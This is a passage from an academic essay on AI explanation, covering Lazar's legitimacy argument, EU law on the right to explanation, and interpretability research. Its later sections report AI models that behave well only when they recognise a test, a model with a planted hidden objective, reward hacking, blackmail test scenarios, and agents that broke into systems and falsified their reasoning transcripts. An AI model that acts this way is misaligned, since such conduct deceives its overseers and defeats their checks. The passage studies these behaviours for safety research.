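Pafla and colleagues could answer that Mae also gave people a way to find out. If the screen skipped ahead again without the banner, they would know that something was wrong. This is an advantage over the assistant's list, which they had no way to check. But this check exposes only faults that disturb the order people can see. If the assistant ranked one emergency below another by mistake, the banner would appear as usual and nobody would notice.

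The clinic's score has the same weakness. Suppose the laboratory's troponin test also came back high for many patients with kidney disease. Priya could still change the entry, predict the result and justify it to Dana. But the clinic would still fast-track the wrong people, because the staff would fully understand the rule without knowing when to distrust it.

In the online game *League of Legends*, an AI system punishes abusive behaviour with penalties that range from chat bans to permanent suspension. Players have to act without knowing how the system works. In *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, Kou and Gui (2020) studied 112 forum discussions, with 3,970 comments, in which players tried to explain these penalties to one another.

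Many of the explanations fit the embodied account well. Some were about the community's rules, such as whether an insult was mild enough to be acceptable. Others were about what to do next, such as appealing to the company or turning off chat with the opposing team. A player who turns off that chat might avoid another penalty whatever the system's exact rules are.

But players also wanted to know how the system worked. One said a penalty would drop one level after about three months. Another replied that this was dangerously wrong, because there was no set period. The company had not published the technical details, so Kou and Gui could not tell whether the players' claims were correct. Players who believed a wrong figure might behave well and never discover their mistake, or might relax too early and lose their accounts.

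### The model and the workplace

Mae explains why the clinic has departed from ticket order, but not why the assistant called number 31 before number 27. Pafla and colleagues hold that what needs explaining emerges from what people are doing. They could say that the people waiting didn't need to know why the assistant chose number 31, and this is true of most of them. But the patient with ticket 27 might well ask why someone else went first, and this question emerges from the same situation. To answer it, someone would have to find out how the assistant ranked the two patients.

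The same idea reveals a weakness in tools that let people try out changes. Pafla and colleagues note that causal models are powerful once people have agreed on the relevant variables, but that in practice people often disagree about which variables are relevant. The bank's website might let Lucie lower her number of late payments from two to one, but give her no way to say that one of them belongs to another customer. The clinic's score has the same weakness because it uses only four facts, so a doctor who thinks something else matters has to be able to override it.

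For engineers, the account is more favourable to looking inside a model than its rhetoric suggests. Pafla and colleagues complain that tracing circuits takes heavy abstraction, expert labour and categories that people have to supply. These are good reasons not to give Dana a circuit diagram. But engineers build, test and repair models, so they can act on parts of a network. The researchers who suppressed the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku used the model's internals just as Priya used the troponin entry. Pafla and colleagues themselves say that explanations of a model's general behaviour often succeed through this kind of practical work.

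An auditor is in a harder position because the organisation being audited usually decides what others can change and see. If the bank's website let applicants vary their income but not their postcode, they could use it for years without learning that the postcode mattered. Making such controls public would help, but the account has no rule for which ones a bank must provide.

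## Explanation as what affected people are owed

To decide which controls and explanations a bank must provide, we need to know why it owes people any. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, derives the duty from power, which A has over B if A can shape B's prospects, options or beliefs and B can't do the same to A. The bank has power over Lucie because it can keep her from buying a house and she has no comparable power over it.

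### From power to explanation

Lazar thinks power over others needs justifying even when people use it well, because it threatens individual freedom, equality and a community's control over its own affairs. Good results are only part of the justification. The powerful must also follow known rules that others can enforce, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and they must have a right to their position, which he calls proper authority. A benevolent dictator might achieve good results and still lack both.

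Explanation matters because people must be able to find out whether power over them is legitimate and authorised. Lazar imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You cannot confirm that the constable is genuine, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority over you.

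A badge would solve this problem without any explanation of how the computer chose its constables. The example therefore supports a duty to prove one's authority more than a duty to explain one's decisions. Lazar's stronger argument for a duty to explain is that people cannot hold officials to a rule unless they can find out whether the officials followed it.

On this account, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the person a decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to do so on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. If publishing the details would let people game the system, the powerful can explain it privately to elected representatives. Kate Vredenburgh instead defends an individual right to explanation, which Lazar regards as compatible with his own view.

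It is unclear whether this duty extends to Lucie's bank. Lazar's strictest requirements apply to those who govern, meaning those who set and enforce an institution's norms. A benefits agency does this, and so does a social media company that polices speech. A single bank may not, since Lucie can apply elsewhere. But if most lenders used SmartCredit, its maker would largely decide who could buy a home. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to inform pretrial detention decisions. The head of the company that makes it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to change its definition of fairness.

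Lazar argues that consent carries little weight without a reasonable alternative, even though the bank could say that Lucie consented when she handed over her passwords. He also argues that nobody can consent on behalf of others, and the French film fans Lucie follows never agreed to help determine her credit score.

### Facts that are not in the network

Lazar defines explaining as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding. He therefore accepts that explanation conveys information, but much of the information he asks for is outside the model:

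| What Lazar wants explained | The question in Lucie's case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Who gets a loan, and could applicants know this beforehand? | The bank's lending policy |
| The evidence | Should the people she follows on Twitter count? | The list of inputs, and a debate about what is relevant |
| Equal treatment | Would a similar applicant of another race get the same score? | Tests of SmartCredit |
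| Robustness | Would an equally accurate network have approved her? | Other networks trained for the same task |
| Responsibility | Who chose SmartCredit and set the pass mark? | Contracts and minutes |
| Authority | What entitles them to decide this way? | The law |

The Australian "Robodebt" scandal shows why such facts matter. An automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, and a lawsuit later revealed that it had averaged their incomes, which Lazar says it should not have done. Someone could have checked every step of its arithmetic without discovering that averaging incomes was illegitimate.

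Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas give a more general version of this argument in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model inscrutable if people can't grasp how it works, and nonintuitive if people can't see why its rules make sense. Suppose SmartCredit subtracted five points for each French film fan an applicant followed. Lucie could understand this rule perfectly and still have no idea what following French film fans has to do with repaying a loan.

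Selbst and Barocas argue that intuition is an unreliable way to judge a model's rules, because machine learning can find relationships that are both strange and real. People who call for explainable models, they say, often assume that a bad rule will look bad once stated. But the French film rule might predict defaults well, while a more natural-sounding rule might rest on biased data. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and why they made their choices. Such documents would help Lucie's case more than a diagram of the network, but a company can write a flattering account of its own choices, so someone has to check it.

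### What the Court of Justice requires

A case much like Lucie's, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that found her not creditworthy enough.

When a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information made her look very creditworthy, although the actual assessment was the opposite. The agency argued that its trade secrets entitled it to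 say no more.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed much more, including the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was true.

The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this standard just by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail. It also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have changed her result, which is what a counterfactual explanation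 does.

The Court set this standard because people have a right to contest automated decisions and can't use it properly unless they understand the reasons for those decisions. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

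### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of its main provisions on explanation. These provisions appear in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

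Article 86 concerns decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 also covers cases where a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing a score. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so Lucie, whose refusal was fully automatic, would rely mainly on the GDPR. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC,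 insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions, a purpose that Article 86 doesn't mention.

Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the maker of a high-risk system has to produce. Several of its points bear on explanation:

- Point 2(b) covers how the system works in general terms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise.
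- Point 2(d) asks, where relevant, where the training data came from and how people selected and labelled them.
- Point 2(e) asks for an assessment of the technical measures that help the organisations using a system to interpret its outputs.
- Point 3 asks about the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and the risk of discrimination.

The documentation requirement will apply to credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027. The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government guide for consumers, gave it as 2 August 2026, and the later amendment doesn't postpone the article. Read literally, the article already applies. But the amendment postpones the rules that class a system as high-risk, also until 2 December 2027, so people may not be able to use the right before then.

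The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that companies put into service before the new rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that already used SmartCredit and didn't change its design might never have to comply. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### Information for the sake of justification

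Under European law, explaining a decision means giving people information about it. The information must also be accurate, since the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of some other procedure. But according to the Court, a person can receive an accurate account and still not understand it. Lucie's bank showed her every operation that led to her score, which is almost exactly what the Court says is not enough. The Court also allows that a counterfactual may be sufficient, so an explanation doesn't necessarily have to describe the model's internals.

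Under the invented formula used earlier, the bank could tell Lucie which of her data it had used, and that she would have scored 610 and got the loan if she had always paid on time. This explanation might well satisfy the Court, but it would not tell her why the pass mark is 600 or why the bank thinks SmartCredit is fair. If SmartCredit penalised people for following French film fans, the bank could meet its duty to explain by saying so clearly, though whether it may use such a rule is a separate legal question.

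Annex IV comes closer to requiring a justification because makers must document the reasons for their design choices. But this documentation is for those who check compliance, and the annex does not require makers to send those reasons to Lucie. The law therefore treats explanation as information that helps people demand a justification. Lucie can use what she learns to contest the refusal, and authorities can use the documentation to examine the whole system. Lazar makes a similar division but puts the public before the individual, the reverse of the GDPR's order.

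### When a good justification is a false explanation

A bank can sincerely justify a decision and still be wrong about what caused it. Suppose it tells Lucie that it refused her because people who pay late often default. The managers believe this, and the statistics support it. But SmartCredit ignored her late payments and marked her down because of the French film fans. The managers have given a normative reason for the refusal but not the explanatory one, and Lucie will spend her appeal arguing about late payments that had no effect on the decision.

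Lazar anticipates this problem by distinguishing an explanation from a "mere justification", which shows only why an act was permissible. He argues that a mere justification can't establish legitimacy because it leaves out how the powerful reached their decision. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. His account therefore requires explanations to be accurate, much as the information-transfer view does.

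The bank could show that its managers were wrong without examining the network's inner workings, by removing the late payments from Lucie's file and finding that her score stayed the same. Other claims are harder to test this way. Lazar wants developers, where possible, to build models that let people identify what each feature contributes, alone and in combination, but SmartCredit's roughly 100,000 inputs form almost 5 billion pairs. Lazar also notes that machine learning systems are good at inferring race from other data, so an auditor who changes only the entry for race may miss discrimination through postcodes or shopping habits.

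Lazar says that publicity doesn't depend on technical explanations of how inscrutable models work. That is convincing for questions such as who chose SmartCredit and on whose authority, but less so for equal treatment, where an auditor may need evidence from inside the network to know what the inputs stand for. Such evidence isn't yet reliable enough to settle the matter, since Mahale found that accepted methods of finding circuits can support contradictory statements for a legal filing.

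Others might question whether explanations matter if a system is accurate, since a patient would probably prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because trials can show whether a treatment works and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors. Accuracy is harder to check in lending, because the bank finds out whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether Lucie would have. Lucie also has less reason to trust the bank, since its interests differ from hers.

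### Whether machines face a higher standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors suspect that critics apply a double standard, asking more of machines than of people. They argue that critics do this partly because they overestimate how transparent people are. The shoppers who chose stockings by position and then gave other reasons show how wrong people can be about why they chose something. Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that citing a machine's reasons and goals is explanation enough, and Zerilli concluded the same in 2022.

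Lazar thinks this argument underestimates people, but his better reply is that legitimacy doesn't depend on knowing what goes on in a decision-maker's mind. A loan officer can show which rules she followed, what evidence she used and whether she treated similar applicants alike, even if she is mistaken about her own motives. A bank can show the same things about SmartCredit. This holds both to the same standard, without requiring an account of her neurons or the system's weights.

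European law treats decisions made with and without AI differently. If a loan officer refused Lucie without using any AI, neither the GDPR provision nor Article 86 would entitle her to an explanation, although her loss would be the same. Part of this difference is defensible. A fault in SmartCredit affects everyone it scores, not just the applicants seen by one prejudiced officer. Good evidence about SmartCredit is also easier to get, because the bank can change one entry in Lucie's file and score it again. An officer who has already refused her can't judge the altered file as if she had never seen the original.

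## Cases where only the inside can tell

Changing one entry in Lucie's file and scoring it again works because SmartCredit treats an altered file exactly as it would treat a real one, but a language model might not. Suppose the bank replaced SmartCredit with a language model, and an auditor sent the model pairs of invented applications that differed only in the postcode. If the model treated both applications in every pair alike, postcodes may make no difference to it, or it may ignore them only when it detects signs of a test, such as two nearly identical applicants in a row.

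Let $f$ be a model that always ignores postcodes, $g$ one that ignores them only in tests, and $T$ the set of applications that $g$ takes for tests. Then

$$f(x)=g(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in T,\qquad f(x)\neq g(x)\ \text{ for some } x\notin T.$$

If everything the auditor sends falls within $T$, the auditor can't tell which model the bank has, however many applications they send. Asking for reasons doesn't help, because both models can output an explanation that cites income and late payments. A long conversation might not help either, since $g$ may treat the auditor's questions as part of the test. The remaining evidence is in the model's internals and its training. This is the best case for the location premise, because the difference matters to real applicants and the usual outside evidence wouldn't reveal it.

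The argument is limited because $f$ and $g$, unlike the two methods of computing "exactly one", disagree about some real applicants. An auditor could therefore catch $g$ from outside by testing it with applications realistic enough to fall outside $T$, or by studying the bank's real decisions. But nobody can tell from the model's good behaviour whether a test was realistic enough. And if the hidden behaviour is rare and very harmful, waiting for it to appear in real use is a bad plan.

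### What the rival accounts can do

Woodward's account can at least describe the difference. If $g$ had not classified the application as a test, it would have used the postcode. This is an ordinary counterfactual, but it involves changing a state of the model rather than an entry in the file. The auditor can try to change that state by making the applications more realistic. If the decisions stay the same, either the model is fair or it still classifies the applications as tests. A researcher with access to the activations can try to change the state directly.

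In an explanation by reasons, someone who takes the intentional stance could say that the model wants to treat applicants equally or that it wants to pass the test. Both explanations would predict every decision the auditor sees. Asking the model can't settle which is right, since models often leave out what influenced them. Chalmers's thought log could settle it by recording the model's goal, but that goal would have to be read from the activations.

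On van Fraassen's theory, the auditor's question is a good one, and a fact about the model's state would be a relevant answer, but the theory doesn't supply that fact. Joint construction does worse because the model is one of the two partners and may adapt what it says to the auditor, a risk that Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

The embodied account has the most trouble. If the bank let the auditor vary any entry on a website, $g$ would respond predictably, and the auditor would learn to anticipate its behavior there. Pafla and colleagues could fairly answer that people also need ways to check real decisions, but someone still has to know that $g$ might behave differently in those decisions than on the website. Lazar's account explains why the auditor is entitled to find out whether it does, but someone else must then do the work of finding out.

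### Turning down test recognition

Something like $g$ appeared in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the case. Anthropic was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, which is behaviour its developers don't want, such as deceiving or harming people. The measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

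Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they take out of the activations or add to them while the model runs. A later audit of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how to make one. Researchers recorded the activations for a prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing, recorded them again for a matching prompt that didn't, and took the difference:

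$$v=h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{control}}.$$

Subtracting a multiple of $v$ should make the model respond more as if it had not recognised a test. With such a vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The tests and prompts were the same, so the perfect result had depended at least partly on something inside the model. The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests put it in unusual situations, the subtraction removed only some of the recognition, and altering activations can disturb a model in other ways.

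### Translating activations into text

A steering vector requires researchers to know what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't. They train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives a list of activations $h$ from one point in a text and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error

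$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right],\qquad z\sim V(h).$$

The idea is that if the activations can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the information in them. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. They also start the training with ordinary summaries of text, because some early attempts without this step ended in gibberish.

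The researchers used the rhyme about the carrot again to test whether the descriptions matter to what the model does. At the end of the first line, the description for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes to related words, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

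Another experiment is closer to the auditor's problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The model's outputs were also evidence of the reward's effect, because it always gave odd numbers when the researchers left out the line of code.

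The method's main fault is that its descriptions contain made-up claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true if they were about the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. But researchers can check only claims about the text the model was reading. If a description says that the model suspects a trick, they have nothing to compare it with.

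### Signs of recognition that the model does not voice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the signs of recognition rose and fell when they should. They took 16 of Anthropic's standard evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and obtained descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions indicated that the model was in a test. An automatic grader made this judgement and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

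A rule of "at least one in 50" is sensitive to false alarms. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would flag

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

of all responses. So the comparison with ordinary use is essential. Among 50 real coding sessions, the rule flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of responses. In seven of those ten, the model had never once said that it might be in a test.

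Steering the model towards test recognition raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tested, and steering it away lowered the rate. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

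The measure can also miss test recognition that the model states outright. In one evaluation, the model learns that Kyle, an engineer who plans to shut it down, is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The model said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated. The 50 random points usually missed the few words in which it said so, and even descriptions taken right beside those words showed no suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation with another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its safety case, the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes.

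These results support the claim, only hypothetical for the bank, that a model can carry signs of recognising a test without showing any in its words. They don't show that Opus 4.6 behaved well because of this recognition, since a model might recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. Showing that would take an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, in which removing the recognition changed the behaviour.

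### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers normally can't check a claim about a model's hidden objective because they don't know what the objective is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors avoided this problem by planting an objective in a model and having auditors search for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI auditors investigate a version of that model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

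The planted objective was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with the automatic graders that developers use to train language models. The planting took two stages. First, the model trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 things that all such graders reward or penalize. For instance, they supposedly reward recipes that include chocolate and penalize advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding that it was doing so.

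An auditor who talks to this model may notice chocolate in an omelette recipe. That is an odd habit, and many things could explain it. The auditor succeeds only by establishing that the model knows of the graders' supposed preferences and exploits them. In the 2026 experiment, the auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers gave different tools in different runs. All the runs in this comparison had the same target:

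| What the auditor could search | Effect of adding text descriptions of activations | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | It could find the objective | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first-stage data, with the invented documents | No benefit, since searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | It found the objective more often | No reliable improvement |

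In a typical success without training data, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of its activations, which labelled the habit as a known bias of graders. The description system had not been trained on the documents or anything like them, but it started as a copy of the target model and so inherited what that model had learned.

The middle row matters for the location premise. An auditor who searched for "reward model" in the first-stage data found the invented study almost at once, without looking inside the model. Auditors with all the data did worse, because they assumed the fault lay in the later training and mostly searched there. The argument therefore has to conclude both that the behaviour alone did not establish the cause and that the training could establish it as well as the internals could. Real models are harder to audit this way,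 since nobody will have written a document that names their objective.

Some of the researchers' choices also favoured the descriptions. They changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after deciding that the earlier rules gave too little. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not the graders. The layer that did work was one where earlier work had already found a relevant feature. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

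### Finding out how the parts work together

Philosophers have also given reasons for looking inside AI systems that don't depend on the possibility of deception. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise explainable AI for mostly following a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose a method to suit each audience and purpose. A counterfactual or LIME explanation may serve Lucie well, but they argue that no number of such explanations can provide knowledge of a network's functional organisation, meaning its working parts and how they act together. People need that knowledge to anticipate what the network will do in situations nobody has tried.

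Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A heatmap would correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons would expect this mistake, and similar ones with other labeled objects. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

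Anyone can confirm this prediction from outside by putting a handwritten label on a piece of fruit, so the example doesn't show that we need to look inside the model. The neurons do give us a reason to try labels in the first place, and to expect the same failure elsewhere. The bank can't test every combination of SmartCredit's inputs, so a similar hint about which ones to try would be very useful.

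Kästner and Crook also describe a successful case, in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied a circuit that detects curves in the image model InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back towards the input. They found that simple line detectors feed into detectors of longer lines and slight curves, which feed into the curve detectors. To check that the curve detectors weren't merely recognising certain curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves in different colours. Finally, one of the researchers followed the description of the circuit to set the weights of a new one by hand, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did.

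Building something from its explanation is about as demanding as a test of that explanation can be. It is also what Wilkenfeld means by understanding, since a few sentences were enough to reproduce what 50,000 numbers do. Passing it doesn't show that the description is the only correct one, because different circuits often pass the same test. Another limitation is that the early layers of an image model do something unusually simple.

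*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* describes a case more like the auditor's. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. If the model then fails an exam on the subject, the knowledge may be gone or only suppressed. The exam result is the same either way, but somebody might be able to recover suppressed knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to suppress the knowledge rather than remove it, and they used individual neurons to help show how.

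### The case against reverse-engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) call the search for mechanisms a mistake because large networks are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model would not need to be so large. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

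Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a discouraging record, calling the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". A neuron in one language model seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

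Kästner and Crook had already answered the argument from complexity. Researchers don't have to describe every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and a fairly abstract description is often enough. Unlike brain scientists, they can also run any experiment they like with complete access to the results. The argument from compression also seems too strong. A paragraph might explain one thing the model does, even though it can't replace the model. The single sentence "It does what it believes graders like" accounts for dozens of odd habits in the model with the planted objective. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because someone who knew that sentence would still not know which of the habits would appear in a particular conversation.

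The record has also improved since May 2025, with Sonnet 4.5 as the clearest example. This counts less against Hendrycks and Hiscott than it may seem, because they also recommend working inside the model. They favour representation engineering, which means finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. The steering vector that exposed Sonnet 4.5 is a tool of this kind. The critics and the people they criticise therefore mostly agree on the location premise, but disagree about how finely the model's internals need to be broken down.

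### A change of aim

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams, had moved some way towards the critics. Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Each project now needs a "proxy task", an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. The team starts with the simplest method that might work. One of their examples of a good task is getting a model to stop recognising when it is being tested.

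Their own work on sparse autoencoders had persuaded them. For much of 2024, they had judged these tools by how closely the tools reproduced a model's activations and how few features this took. They came to think that such scores were little guide to what the tools were good for, and they learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

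Nanda and colleagues admit that full reverse-engineering might work with more time, and they don't call it useless. They say the new approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that the label doesn't matter. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, so demanding visible usefulness may discourage the most important discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. Both commenters could be right about different researchers, but neither gives a reason to expect that a complete account of a large model is achievable.

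Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that outside evidence is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that models have done real damage, and investigators want to know what led them to do it.

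According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already monitors models in use with systems based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard, which fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found about invented details.

### Detecting a problem without understanding it

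A monitor can detect a behaviour even if nobody knows how the model produces it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a monitor for reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut, such as copying a hidden answer key, without doing the task. The researchers averaged a model's activations on simple examples of code with cheating and on examples without it, then used the difference between the averages as a direction and trained probes to detect it. When they looked for ordinary web text that activated this direction, they found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about a program that hid information it would need later. The probes caught cases that another model missed when given only the written reasoning.

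This is good evidence that the activations contain something useful that the text does not, but it does not show what the model computes, in which steps, or why it took the shortcut. Šekrst and Geld make the same point about text descriptions in their title, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. What a probe detects may only correlate with the behaviour, as the reading on Woodward's barometer correlates with a storm without causing it. Steering goes further, because changing the activations changes the behaviour, and on Woodward's account that makes them part of an explanation. Yet the researchers who subtracted the vector from Sonnet 4.5 did not need to know how the model recognises a test, or how recognition leads to good behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that their interpretable neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled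 examples, which suggests that looking inside is not useful because it gives readable accounts.

Detection doesn't always require looking inside the model either. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from their message board, with no evidence from the model's activations. OpenAI says that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. Still, the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and the investigators found that about 7% of those they evaluated had been altered in places. Even a large amount of text is poor evidence about a model that has a motive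 to edit it.

When a monitor raises an alarm, a security team can stop the model without understanding anything about its network. So these monitors support the location premise but are not evidence about transfer. The audit of the planted objective comes closer to supporting both, because the auditor ended with a short, true statement of why the model behaved as it did, and part of the evidence came from inside the model. But another language model, not a person, read that statement and graded it against an answer the researchers already had. The experiment did not test whether a person who read the statement would make a better decision about releasing the model.
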